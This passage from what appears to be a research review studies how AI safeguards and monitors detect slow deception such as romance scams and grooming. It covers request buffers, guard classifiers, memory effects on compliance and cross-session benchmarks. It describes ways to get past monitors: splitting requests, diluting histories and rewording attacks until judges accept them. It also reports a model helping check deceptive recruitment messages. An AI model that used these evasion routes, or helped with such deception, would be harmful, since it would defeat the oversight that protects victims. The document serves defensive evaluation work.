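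Ranking requests by score helps even if the scores are mediocre. If the scores of harmful and innocent requests follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.76 would place about 3 of the 10 harmful requests among the top 30. The latest 30 requests would contain 0.75 of them on average, so ranking gives the model about four times as much evidence for the same amount of reading.

Diluting the history with innocent requests still weakens the buffer. If 10 of 4,000 requests are harmful, the same calculation puts fewer than one of them in the top 30 on average. A long history also makes innocent people look worse, because the buffer contains only their 30 most suspicious requests. The researchers found that dilution could still raise false alarms significantly for every classifier they tried.

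When they set the buffer to catch 90% of harmful cases, between 81% and 87% of its flags were wrong, depending on the dilution. The paper mislabels these figures "FPR", as Gressel and colleagues did in their filter test. When one request in 400 was harmful, judging requests one at a time produced flags that were wrong more than 99% of the time. The buffer could therefore help a company choose accounts for human review, but it is unsuited to automatic bans, especially since attackers are probably much rarer among real users than in the experiment.

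An AUC also doesn't measure how early a monitor flags an attacker. The attacks used at most 12 requests to the guarded model per question, so a monitor that relies on a long history might flag the attacker only after the last answer. The buffer works only if the company can link the requests to one user, which is harder when an attacker spreads them over several accounts.

### Does a romance scam work the same way?

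An attacker doesn't need to split up the trust-building stage, because the relationship is already built through separate, harmless messages. GPT-5 had reason to refuse many pieces of the biology questions, but a model usually has no reason to refuse to write a warm reply to a widower. Requests for such messages therefore don't meet the benchmark's requirement that safe models refuse the question.

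This also undermines the buffer, which relies on harmful requests looking slightly worse than innocent ones. In the invented case of Elena, two requests gave her contradictory life stories, but neither is suspicious on its own, so a buffer that ranks them separately could drop both. A monitor would have to keep requests because they concern the same persona to expose the contradiction.

In other respects, a scam worker is easier to monitor than the attackers in the benchmark. Someone who uses an account for the scam all day mixes in few unrelated requests, so even the latest 100 requests contain plenty of evidence for a monitor that can recognise it. The worker also can't finish in 12 requests, because each reply depends on the target's last message. If the scam lasts weeks, a monitor has many chances to flag it before anyone asks for money.

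Scoring is harder because a biology question has one correct option, while many different replies could make a lonely person feel understood, and their effect may not appear for days. Jones and colleagues came closest to measuring something similar. They asked models to write three tweets that would make a particular user think worse of a politician, and used GPT-4 to simulate the user. Combining Mistral 7B with Claude 3 Opus worked better than either model alone, by 5% with one target and by 33% when the same tweets had to sway two people. But the simulated users were based on tweets from accounts in a Russian disinformation operation, and GPT-4 predicted their reaction to a few posts, not their trust in a partner. Chen's comparison with real customers also suggests that simulated people can be too easy to persuade.

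Even a good score might show little uplift, because some open models can already run a simulated scam to the point of requesting a bank transfer. If an open model won the trust of 40% of targets and a guarded commercial model won the trust of 45%, a study would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Deceiving 3,000 people for weeks would be hard to justify.

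Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can serve as an imperfect stand-in for a person without expert skills. In a scam compound, the worker is such a person, so a useful test would measure how much more the worker achieves with a guarded model than with the best open one. The guarded model could help more even if the two write equally well because, as the researchers point out, a commercial service may be faster or come with better tools.

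The decomposition model fits the tasks that support the relationship better than it fits the relationship itself. A scam operation needs dating profiles, translations and fake websites. A model might refuse to build a fraudulent investment site, but most of the pages resemble those of an honest business, and an evaluator can check whether the finished site works. Brown and colleagues give a similar example from an OpenAI report. People applying for remote jobs under false identities used models to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Open models can already write a short profile or translate a friendly note, so a guarded model probably provides the most uplift on larger software tasks.

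Anthropic described a real case of this kind in September 2026. An Iranian group targeting people inside Iran used free Claude accounts to build spying software, fake login pages and pages under an invented Persian-language news brand. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards "performed less consistently" once the group broke the work into smaller tasks in later sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those sessions, and the tasks had also changed, so the case doesn't show how much of the difference came from the splitting.

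Another operation in the same report was closer to a relationship scam. A Chinese-speaking operator tried to recruit people in Syria as paid informants on Uyghur armed units. Over several days, Claude drafted approaches in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies and played an expert who checked whether the deceptive messages would convince their targets. It declined several requests for covert interrogation and large-scale use of fake personas, but it checked the messages even though that task did not look harmless. An evaluator should therefore test the openly deceptive request as well as the smaller requests it is split into. If the model complies with both, splitting was not needed to get past the safeguard.

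## Classifiers that read the whole conversation

A groomer's first messages look much like the start of a friendship, so researchers who study child grooming needed conversation-level classifiers years before chatbots could build relationships with people. They developed a way to score early warnings. Their data also show how a detector can score very well without learning much about grooming.

### Early detection of grooming

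Much of this research uses chat logs from PAN 2012, a competition in which teams tried to identify sexual predators. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) explains that the organisers cut the chats into 222,000 short segments, of which 2.58% involved grooming. They started a new segment whenever a chat paused for more than 25 minutes, and did not keep the segments in order. A detector can learn to recognise a grooming segment from these data, but nobody can tell how early in the relationship it would have done so.

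Vogt and colleagues therefore defined a different task, in which the detector receives a chat one message at a time and decides after each one whether to raise a warning. It can never declare an unfinished chat safe, because a groomer could then get past it with a long, harmless opening.

This task needs complete chats. The researchers found 497 complete grooming chats, averaging about 2,000 messages, in another collection. They had no complete innocent chats, so they used the innocent PAN segments, which averaged 36 messages.

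Their detector uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, to classify the latest 50 messages as grooming or not each time a new message arrives. It raises a warning when more than five of the last ten results are positive. A higher threshold made the warnings more accurate, but they came later and the detector missed more grooming. With the threshold at five, the best version gave its warning after a median of 18 messages.

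### A score that rewards early warning

Researchers usually score a detector by its precision (P), the share of its alarms that are right, and its recall (R), the share of harmful cases it catches. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 ignores timing, so Vogt and colleagues used latency-weighted F1, a measure from research on detecting depression. A warning at message l receives a penalty that rises from 0 towards 1:

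penalty(l) = −1 + 2 / (1 + exp(−p(l − 1))).

The number p controls how fast the penalty grows. The final score is

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × (1 − median penalty),

where the median covers the harmful chats that the detector caught.

Vogt and colleagues set p to about 0.0123, which makes the penalty 0.5 at message 90. By that point, the typical grooming chat contained about 20 grooming messages. A detector with an F1 of 0.90 that always warns at message 40 has a penalty of 0.24 and a final score of 0.90 × 0.76 = 0.69. If it always warned at message 200 instead, its penalty would be 0.84 and its score 0.90 × 0.16 = 0.14. Even a detector that made no errors would score only 0.16 if it always warned that late.

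That value of p would be too strict for a slow romance scam. If a scammer typically writes for 1,000 messages before asking for money, a tester might instead set p so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at 1,000 messages. The same two detectors would then score 0.88 and 0.80. Testers should choose p before seeing any results, based on when the harm happens.

The median also hides late warnings. A detector that warned at message 10 in 51% of scams, and after the money was sent in the other 49%, would get the same speed as one that always warned at message 10. Reporting the share of scams caught before the first request for money would show the difference.

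### What the high scores measure

All the grooming chats in the PAN data came from Perverted Justice, an American group whose adult volunteers posed as children to help the authorities convict predators. Vogt and colleagues cite linguists who found that these chats lack the forceful persuasion and extortion that occur with real victims. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025) compared chats involving real victims, police officers and decoys. The amount of coded language and the models' performance both differed between the groups. A detector that works on chats with decoys may therefore miss predators who write more indirectly.

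Because all the grooming chats in the PAN data come from Perverted Justice, a classifier could also score well by learning how that site's chats differ from those on other sites. This may explain part of the F1 of 0.99 that a small Llama 3.2 model reached at identifying predators in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone in grooming chat* (2025). The organisers had also labelled chats by source rather than content, so some of the "innocent" ones from Omegle, a site that paired strangers, may contain grooming. The model classified chats without regard to how far they had progressed, so its score isn't evidence that it can detect grooming early.

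Length can also reveal which chats in a test set are grooming. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 69 complete grooming chats and 11,733 innocent segments, none of which had more than 150 messages. A rule that flagged every chat at message 151 would never raise a false alarm in this test, but in real use it would flag every innocent conversation that reached that length.

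The same flaw appears in tests of chatbot safeguards. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) found that in one data set every gradual attack had three user turns and every comparison conversation had one, so counting turns separated them perfectly. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) predicted which of 7,525 multi-turn jailbreaks would succeed with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.991. But failed attacks ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones stopped after about three. When the comparison used only the first six turns of conversations at least that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

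An and colleagues also checked whether detectors warned for a good reason. They used data in which annotators had labelled each message by its stage, and counted a warning as correct only if it came at a message where the adult was introducing sexual topics or trying to arrange contact. By this standard, the 2021 detector's precision was 4.7%. Nearly half of its warnings came at neutral messages and another 29% at exchanges of personal information, so it was fast partly because it flagged small talk.

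An's team trained a new detector with a reward for early warnings and a penalty for premature ones. It waited longer before warning, with 47.5% precision and 98.3% recall. However, a simpler version without the reward did better when any warning during a grooming chat counted as correct, with a latency-weighted F1 of 0.49 against 0.40. Waiting for a clear sign is worth the delay mainly when someone has to check the warning and needs evidence to act on.

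### Designs used with language models

The simplest way to monitor a chatbot is to reread the whole conversation after every reply. *TRACE* (2026) describes a version of Llama Guard 3 that does this, with instructions to consider what the user's requests are building towards. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) tested four guard models on scam conversations. The best one, MD-Judge, missed 4.5% of the scams in one data set and had an F1 of 0.90, so about 15% of its alarms were wrong. That share would probably be higher in real traffic, where scams are probably far less common than in the test. The result is for whole conversations, so it doesn't show how early the model would have raised the alarm.

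Anthropic's classifiers judge what a model writes in the context of the exchange. An earlier version examined the output without the request, and attackers got past it by having the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. A classifier that also reads the request can recognise the substitution. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors every exchange with a probe, a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to stop the reply.

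In a month-long background trial on real traffic, this system would have refused 0.05% of requests, clearing about 99% of what the probe had escalated. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing required. Attackers hired to test the system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four, so an improvement is plausible, but the difference could be due to chance.

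All of these attacks concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training method is poorly suited to slow deception. Cunningham and colleagues designed it to let the probe rate the start of an exchange as harmless when the harm comes later. This prevents false alarms, but in a scam the harm may come only after a human has taken over the conversation. A scam classifier would need training examples that label the trust-building stage itself as harmful.

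A sequential monitor updates a running record after each turn, so it doesn't need to reread the whole conversation. Mishra and colleagues built one that tracks how far the topic has moved, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model has begun to refuse less often. They tested it on attempts to obtain forbidden instructions piece by piece, to assemble private information, and to gradually change a conversation's purpose. Each harmful conversation was paired with a harmless one that had the same topic and the same eight user turns.

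Three existing models that read the full transcripts separated these machine-written twins almost perfectly, so the test was probably too easy. On a separate set of human-written attacks, the running monitor had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.70 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.997 for Qwen3Guard, so the best full-transcript model was still more accurate. The running monitor's advantage is that it produces a score at every turn without rereading the transcript. But the human-written conversations had only three user turns, and the topic drifts and personal details accumulate in a romance too.

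Another way to shorten the reading is for the monitor to use a running summary, like the one that gave the AI partner in Gressel's team's study a memory of earlier days. This works only if the summary includes the right facts. It may leave out the country where "Elena" said she was born because the detail seems trivial, and the monitor would then miss the contradiction if she later named a different one.

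In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a system that summarises interactions in two stages. A model first reduces each interaction to a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that rates possible harm and cites examples for a human to check. Staff judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The paper gives no such figures for the final reports, although reviewers read these first.

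Anthropic built this system for a version of Claude that can operate a computer. Clicking a button might be part of testing a website or of running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Apart from known testers' activity, the most harmful behaviour the system found was a small amount of advertising spam. Relationship scams would test the summaries harder, because the evidence may lie in small personal details.

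### How often an alarm is right

Scams are so rare that most alarms are false. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 9,999 innocent accounts to catch 90 of 100 scammers. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is a scam, a classifier with the same error rates has a precision of 90 / (90 + 9,999), or about 0.9%.

For half of the alarms to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in 11,000.

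Grooming research also shows that precision falls when the target is rarer. Vogt and colleagues reported a precision of 82% in a test where 10.8% of segments involved grooming. Their figures imply a false positive rate of about 2.6%. When An and colleagues tested the same design with only 69 grooming chats among 11,802, its precision was 21.5%, counting any warning during a grooming chat as correct. With a false positive rate of 2.6%, the expected precision would be about 19%, so rarity explains nearly all of the fall. At that same rate, precision would be about 0.4% if 1 chat in 10,000 involved grooming. The detector from An's team has a false positive rate of about 0.5%, which would raise precision to only 2%. Even these estimates are generous, because the innocent chats were so short.

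A second review stage can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a human or a slower model reviews the 10,089 alarms in the example above, confirming 90% of the real scams and clearing 99% of the innocent conversations. That leaves 81 scams and about 100 innocent conversations, so 45% of the remaining alarms are correct. But the two stages together miss 19 scams in 100, compared with 10 for the first stage alone. Human reviewers who spend five minutes on each conversation would also need about 840 hours and would read the private messages of nearly 10,000 innocent people.

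The benefit also depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If both mistake an intense courtship for a scam, the second stage may clear only 90% of the innocent conversations, which would put precision at about 7%. A tester should therefore measure the second stage on conversations the first stage flagged, since a random sample would contain too few of these difficult cases.

A review stage also means that a false alarm need not affect the user, so the first stage can be more sensitive, as Anthropic's probe is. Vogt and colleagues recommend that trained professionals confirm a grooming alert before anyone stops the chat or calls the police. They also warn that a detector tuned for speed could give those professionals more alerts than they can handle.

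### Telling a scam from a courtship

Any such classifier could mistake romance for deception, because people falling in love also show warmth, flatter each other and talk daily. Vogt and colleagues ran into this problem when their detector flagged excerpts from grooming chats that they thought could just as well have come from a conversation between lovers. The innocent chats in their data included hardly any between couples, so the detector could treat affection as a sign of grooming.

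General-purpose models can make this mistake too, especially when the question suggests an answer. *Not Everything Is Online Grooming* (Prosser and Edwards, 2024) tested six models on eight real conversations that did not involve grooming. The models reported more false risks when asked whether someone was "at risk of online grooming" than when asked only whether the person was at risk. Claude 3 Opus treated a girl's liking for Justin Bieber as evidence that she sought male approval. Newer models may judge better, but a tester who asks "Is this a romance scam?" should also try a neutral question.

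A useful signal has to be much more common in scams than in real relationships. Requests for secrecy meet this standard when an adult is talking to a child. Vogt and colleagues list isolating the child from other people among the signs of grooming. *Enhanced online grooming detection employing context determination and message-level analysis* also argues that a detector must identify adult-child communication as well as sexual language. Between adults, secrecy is weaker evidence, because people also hide relationships from disapproving relatives or employers.

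A shift in the conversation to money is stronger evidence, and it can appear before the extraction stage, in the scammer's first mentions of successful investments. But couples also discuss rent and debts, so a narrower signal is better, such as a tip about a particular trading platform from someone the target has never met.

Contradictory life stories may be the strongest evidence of the three, since few honest people claim to have been born in two countries. But a careful scammer can stay consistent with each target, and then a monitor can find the contradictions only by comparing conversations with different targets. Novelists and people who enjoy role-play also invent life stories.

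None of these studies measured how often each signal occurs in romance scams and in matched courtships. The table uses invented rates to show what we would learn from such measurements, again assuming that 1 conversation in 10,000 is a scam.

| Signal | Scams that contain it | Courtships that contain it | Chance of a scam if it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily warmth | 95% | 95% | 0.01% |
| Request for secrecy | 30% | 3% | 0.1% |
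| Tip about a trading platform | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Contradictory life story | 20% | 0.1% | 2% |

At these rates, no single signal would justify an accusation. If the signals occur independently, a trading tip and a contradictory life story together raise the chance of a scam to about 62%, but only 16% of scams contain both. Adding a request for secrecy raises the chance to 94%. A company that waited for all three signals would rarely accuse an innocent couple, but it would miss more than 95% of scams. It could instead send a conversation for review after one signal and require more evidence before banning anyone.

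To find the real rates, an evaluator would need scam chats and benign chats matched for length, including some between couples who keep secrets and talk about money. The evaluator could then remove one signal at a time from the scam chats and check whether the classifier still flags them. If it still flags a scam after all three signals are gone, it may be reacting to affection. The evaluator could check this by measuring its false positive rate on the couples' chats.

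## Memory that carries over between sessions

A memory feature carries part of one session into the next. This can help keep a false persona consistent, change how readily the model complies with a request, and preserve or lose evidence of the deception. In several experiments, stored context made models more agreeable, and in one it made them answer harmful requests more often. Most of these experiments did not use the memory built into real assistants, and none tested a scam that builds trust over many sessions.

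### How assistants store and use memories

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts that the model usually saved only when a user asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, added in April 2025, that draws on many past chats and writes its own summary of the user. The 2026 version builds on this process and also revises entries as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary shown to users may omit details, and ChatGPT looks for past context only when it is likely to improve a response.

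Claude saves short entries by topic during a chat. An older version instead rewrote a summary every 24 hours, as Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their old chats and retrieve the relevant parts. Gemini lets users save facts, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes. Its past-chats setting is on by default where Google has released it.

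These memory features store information about the account holder, who in the invented case of Elena is the scam worker. An operator who runs a persona in its own app can build a separate memory of each target, as Gressel's team did with daily summaries. The AI company decides what its own assistant stores, but not what an operator puts into a prompt.

### Keeping a persona consistent

Models tend to drift out of character. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that their knowledge, style and consistency in a role all declined over long dialogues. Storing the persona's history outside the model can help. *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency* (2026) reports that a persona with this kind of storage could stay consistent even when a different model took over. The results come from the system's own logs, so they don't show how a stranger would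 respond after two months. But if the results hold more widely, banning a scammer from one company's model may not end Elena's relationships, because the scammer can give her stored history to another company's model.

Some evidence suggests that people like to be remembered. In a user study of a companion agent, *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026), 17 participants commented on its recall of earlier conversations, such as one person's liking for mangoes. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that presented itself as familiar with one that acted as a stranger in each of two sessions. Participants who talked about facts first and feelings second were keener to continue with the familiar one. This gap already existed in the first session (5.48 against 4.43), when the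 chatbot had nothing to remember, so the claim of familiarity may matter as much as the memory.

Memory can also expose a false persona. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical office assistant that retrieves one diabetic patient's records while answering another. A scam agent with dozens of targets could make the same mistake and console one man about the death of another man's wife.

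### Whether history makes a model more compliant

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory, and it says in its documentation that ChatGPT makes limited use of context for safety in "rare, high-risk situations", even when a user has turned memory off. Neither change is evidence that long conversations have become safer. OpenAI does not specify in that documentation which situations qualify, so a scam made of friendly messages may not.

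Later research on long conversations gives mixed results, so a long or pleasant history doesn't automatically weaken a safeguard. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe responses from one open model fell from 46% at turn 11 to 28% in conversations that ran to turn 101. The simulated users were adversarial throughout, so their persistence could explain the decline as much as the length does. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to requests, and some models refused more often and others less. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single harmless exchange before the request made all nine models less compliant.

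The content of the history seems to matter more. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models the same harmful requests with and without three harmless memories of the user's life. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests without memories and to 25% to 29% with them, depending on the memory system. In the financial category, the closest to scams, the rate rose from 5% to between 20% and 26%. The paper's largest relative increase was 243.7%, for DeepSeek-V3.2, which went from 9.0% to 30.9%.

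Guo and colleagues then added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness. Harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the request, which suggests that the memories provided an innocent explanation for it. A stored history describing a long-distance relationship might similarly make a worker's request for another affectionate message seem innocent. However, the models are now old, and the main comparison lacked a control with irrelevant memories of equal length.

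*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did include such a control. The Meta team gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to tempt them into agreeing with the user, and measured how often they agreed when they should have objected. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised this rate by 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

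The researchers also tried 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation. Unrelated science and coding questions lowered the rate of wrongful agreement by 1.45 points, while conversations that revealed a person's life and views raised it by 1.7 to 2.55. The personal conversations thus produced a rate about 3 to 4 points higher than the neutral one. A comparison with no history would have understated this effect, because the added length itself lowered the rate. The experiment measured only agreement, and a model that flatters its user may still refuse to help with fraud.

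Real chat histories can increase sycophancy less than memory profiles made from them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 students and asked models for advice in situations where the person asking had behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 4 was 2 percentage points more likely to find no fault with the user when given the chats as context, and 33 points more likely when given a memory profile distilled from them. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the difference.

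A user's false belief stored in memory may be more dangerous than a stored history of friendliness. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a mistaken belief in one conversation, then asked the model a related question in another. They counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistaken one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 1.6% of the time with the full earlier chat and 40.2% with only snippets from Mem0, a commercial memory service. The effect was large on moral questions but small on scientific and medical ones, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

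Mem0 tended to store what the user believed and drop the assistant's correction, so the assistant's firm criticism in the earlier chat made almost no difference on moral questions. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, but a scammer has no reason to admit anything. Suppose the worker claims to be Elena, and the model asks whether the widower knows who is really writing to him. A memory that keeps only "the user is Elena" would carry the lie into the next session without the model's doubt about it.

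Reminders may limit the damage, at least within one conversation. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented at ICML 2026, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared 27 matched twelve-turn conversations between nine simulated users and a model that received periodic grounding prompts, one safety instruction, or neither. The periodic prompts lowered the score for endorsing unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points, on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. They found no difference between periodic prompts and the single instruction. The pilot used no memory feature and had no condition without history, so it can't show how much of the problem the history caused.

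### What memory keeps and what it loses

Memory could help a model notice Elena's contradictory birthplaces, but only if both are kept, and summaries lose a lot of detail. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a test in which Claude compressed 2,000 facts about drugs by a factor of about 37. Of 20 facts checked afterwards, 8 remained. If each birthplace had the same 40% chance of being kept, independently of the other, both would be kept only 16% of the time.

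Repeated summarising makes the loss of detail worse. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested a prompt that told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to keep safety rules while compressing the rest. 53% of the rules survived one round of compression, and 10% survived five. Suspicious details that the model hasn't been told to keep could disappear at least as fast.

A memory system that updates itself might also erase a contradiction by treating a user's second stated birthplace as a correction of the first. OpenAI offers a version history of saved memories on some plans, which could preserve both.

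According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude's memory excludes by design anything that violates the company's usage policy and, by default, sensitive subjects such as health. These rules protect users, but they also mean that memory should contain no record of an openly fraudulent request, while it may keep a harmless-looking note about a boyfriend abroad.

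A detail missing from memory may still be in the original chat, where a safeguard with access to the logs could find it. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a saved memory can also outlast the chat it came from. If the user deletes the memory too, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days, but many romance scams last longer than that.

The format of the stored memory also affects what carries over. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's snippets with a summary of both the user's and the assistant's side of the conversation, the model adopted the user's mistaken moral view 12.8% of the time, down from 41.0%. The summary was about as long as the snippets, so the improvement did not depend on storing more text. The researchers expect such summaries to work less well as histories grow and old claims start to conflict.

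### A test that separates length from content

A tester can measure how trust-building affects refusals by making the same final request with no history, after a neutral history, and after a trust-building history of equal length. The figures below are invented.

| History before the request | Refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| Neutral | 93 |
| Trust-building | 78 |

Length accounts for 2 points (95 − 93) and content for 15 points (93 − 78). Without the neutral history, the tester would attribute all 17 points to trust.

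With 100 attempts per history, the 95% confidence interval for the content effect runs from about 5 to 25 points, so the effect is probably real. The interval for the length effect runs from about −5 to 9, so that effect could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability would take about 2,200 attempts per history. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, so the tester should use many different requests instead of repeating one. The model also needs to refuse these requests some of the time, or the rate will have little room to change.

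The "content" of a trust-building history can still combine a friendly tone, the same subject as the request and a false premise. Testers can separate their effects with further histories, such as a friendly one about an unrelated subject. They should also follow each history with an innocent request, since becoming less cautious about everything is a different problem from becoming less cautious with a particular user.

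To test a memory feature, the tester builds up the memory over several sessions and then makes the request in a new one. Al-Tawaha and colleagues froze copies of an agent's memory at several points, tested each copy with the same requests, and compared the answers with those of an agent without memory. When they instead ran agents through an Enron employee's emails in order, violations accumulated with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. With fixed requests, violations caused by memory still rose as harmless records built up. These violations were mostly leaks of private information, not deception.

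### Missing evidence from real products

No experiment described here tested whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, using its own memory feature, becomes more likely to help with a slow scam after weeks of trust-building. Most researchers put the history or profile into the prompt themselves, while Bensal's team used separate memory services.

In the closest test on real products, *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok store a preference for an unsafe programming method, then asked for code in new sessions. These stored preferences raised the rate of vulnerable code by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the programming language.

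Their results also suggest that text in a prompt is a poor substitute for a product's memory. ChatGPT warned about the risk in 67% of its vulnerable answers when the preference was in the user's prompt, but in only 28% when the same preference was in memory. For Gemini, the figures were 58% and 15%. Both assistants were 2025 versions, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Chen and colleagues also tested a filter on the stored memories, and it caught every risky entry. But those entries openly stated an unsafe preference. A filter would have much less to detect in an entry saying that the user writes to a widower every morning.

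ChatGPT's current settings would make the missing experiment fairly simple. A temporary chat can use existing memories without adding new ones, so a tester could repeat the final request there without changing the memory. An unpersonalised temporary chat would provide the comparison without memory. In Claude, a tester can turn memory off for a single chat. But a chat with memory on may save new entries, so the tester would need to check the stored topics and restore them between attempts.

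## Detection across separate sessions and accounts

A scam worker who opens a new session every morning spreads the evidence across sessions, and a memory feature may never store it. But the AI company may still have the logs, so a safeguard could look for patterns across one account's sessions, or across several accounts if it can link them. Two benchmarks from 2026, CSTM-Bench and FragBench, test whether detectors can find a harmful aim spread over many sessions. Both concern cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and neither includes a scammer courting a victim.

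### CSTM-Bench

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents 54 scenarios, each a series of sessions with a workplace AI agent such as a customer-support assistant. A short policy sets out what the agent may do. In 26 scenarios, each with a different type of attack, requests that mostly resemble routine work add up to a breach of the policy. Another 14 contain only ordinary work, and the last 14 contain innocent work arranged to look like an attack, such as a long run of approvals followed by one more request. The attacks are split into 109 fragments among about 1,100 sessions. A language model wrote the conversations from hand-made plans.

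Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. A per-session judge reads each session separately and flags the scenario if any session breaks the policy. A full-log reader receives every user message in order and gives one verdict. A buffer reader receives up to 50 items that a ranking program selects. This buffer is similar to the single-user buffer of suspicious requests described earlier.

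The original attacks were too easy, because the per-session judge caught all 26. Azarafrooz therefore had a stronger model reword the flagged sessions until the judge accepted them, while keeping details such as file names and web addresses. This hid 12 attacks from the judge completely. (The paper's text gives 14, but its tables show 12.)

| Detector | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | Ordinary scenarios wrongly flagged (of 14) | Attack-like innocent scenarios wrongly flagged (of 14) |
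|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full-log reader | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Buffer reader | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The judge's drop from 26 to 14 follows from the design. The full-log reader's result is more informative because that reader received the whole log and still missed half of the reworded attacks. The longest log was less than 15% of the text the model can take in at once, so lack of space can't explain the misses. Azarafrooz attributes them to dilution, in which a large amount of innocent material outweighs a few suspicious messages.

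The buffer reader did best, and the lists of missed attacks show that this was mainly because the buffer kept suspicious sessions from getting lost. Of the 14 attacks in which at least one session looked suspicious by itself, it caught 13 and the full-log reader caught eight. Its lead had little to do with connecting harmless-looking sessions, since it caught six of the 12 attacks that no single session gave away and the full-log reader caught five.

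Even this lead is uncertain. The two readers disagreed on eight reworded attacks, and the buffer reader caught seven of those. If the readers were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Each attack scenario had only 22 to 40 messages, so a 50-item buffer could hold every message in a scenario. The improvement may therefore come from the ranking, the merging of similar messages or the buffer reader's different instructions, rather than from reading less. Azarafrooz says every number should be treated as "directional" because the benchmark is small and all the detectors used one company's models.

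Reading everything also takes a lot of computation. One pass over the 54 logs used 2.77 million tokens, or about 51,000 per scenario. A live monitor can't wait until the end, and if it rereads the whole log after every message, the amount it reads each time keeps growing, as it does for an agent that resends its whole conversation. Over a scenario with 26 messages, it would read about 13.5 times as much as a single pass, and over a two-month courtship with 2,400 messages, about 1,200 times as much. A buffer limits how much the model reads each time. It saves more computation if its order stays the same, because servers can reuse their calculations for text that hasn't changed, but on average only the top 44% of the buffer stayed in place between readings.

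This stability makes up 30% of the benchmark's overall score. The full-log reader has no buffer, so it receives a perfect stability score by default and ranks above the buffer reader overall, despite catching fewer attacks and raising more false alarms. The separate counts in the table are a better guide than the overall score.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, ran a larger comparison with 336 scenarios. A detector that judged sessions separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, a 20-message buffer caught 72.0%, and their own design caught 75.0%. The last two differ by about five attacks, which could easily be chance. Their design keeps a checklist for each account. Experts list the components that a type of attack needs, and a model permanently marks the ones each session produced.

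The checklist avoids a weakness of the buffer, whose recall fell from 59% to 43% when repeated messages filled it. A scam worker's history is full of near-identical good-morning messages, which could crowd Elena's contradictory birthplaces out of the buffer. But errors add up on a permanent checklist, as they do with per-message filters. If each innocent session had a 0.1% chance of ticking a given box, independently of the other sessions and boxes, about 16% of innocent accounts would have ticked all four boxes on a four-part list after 1,000 sessions.

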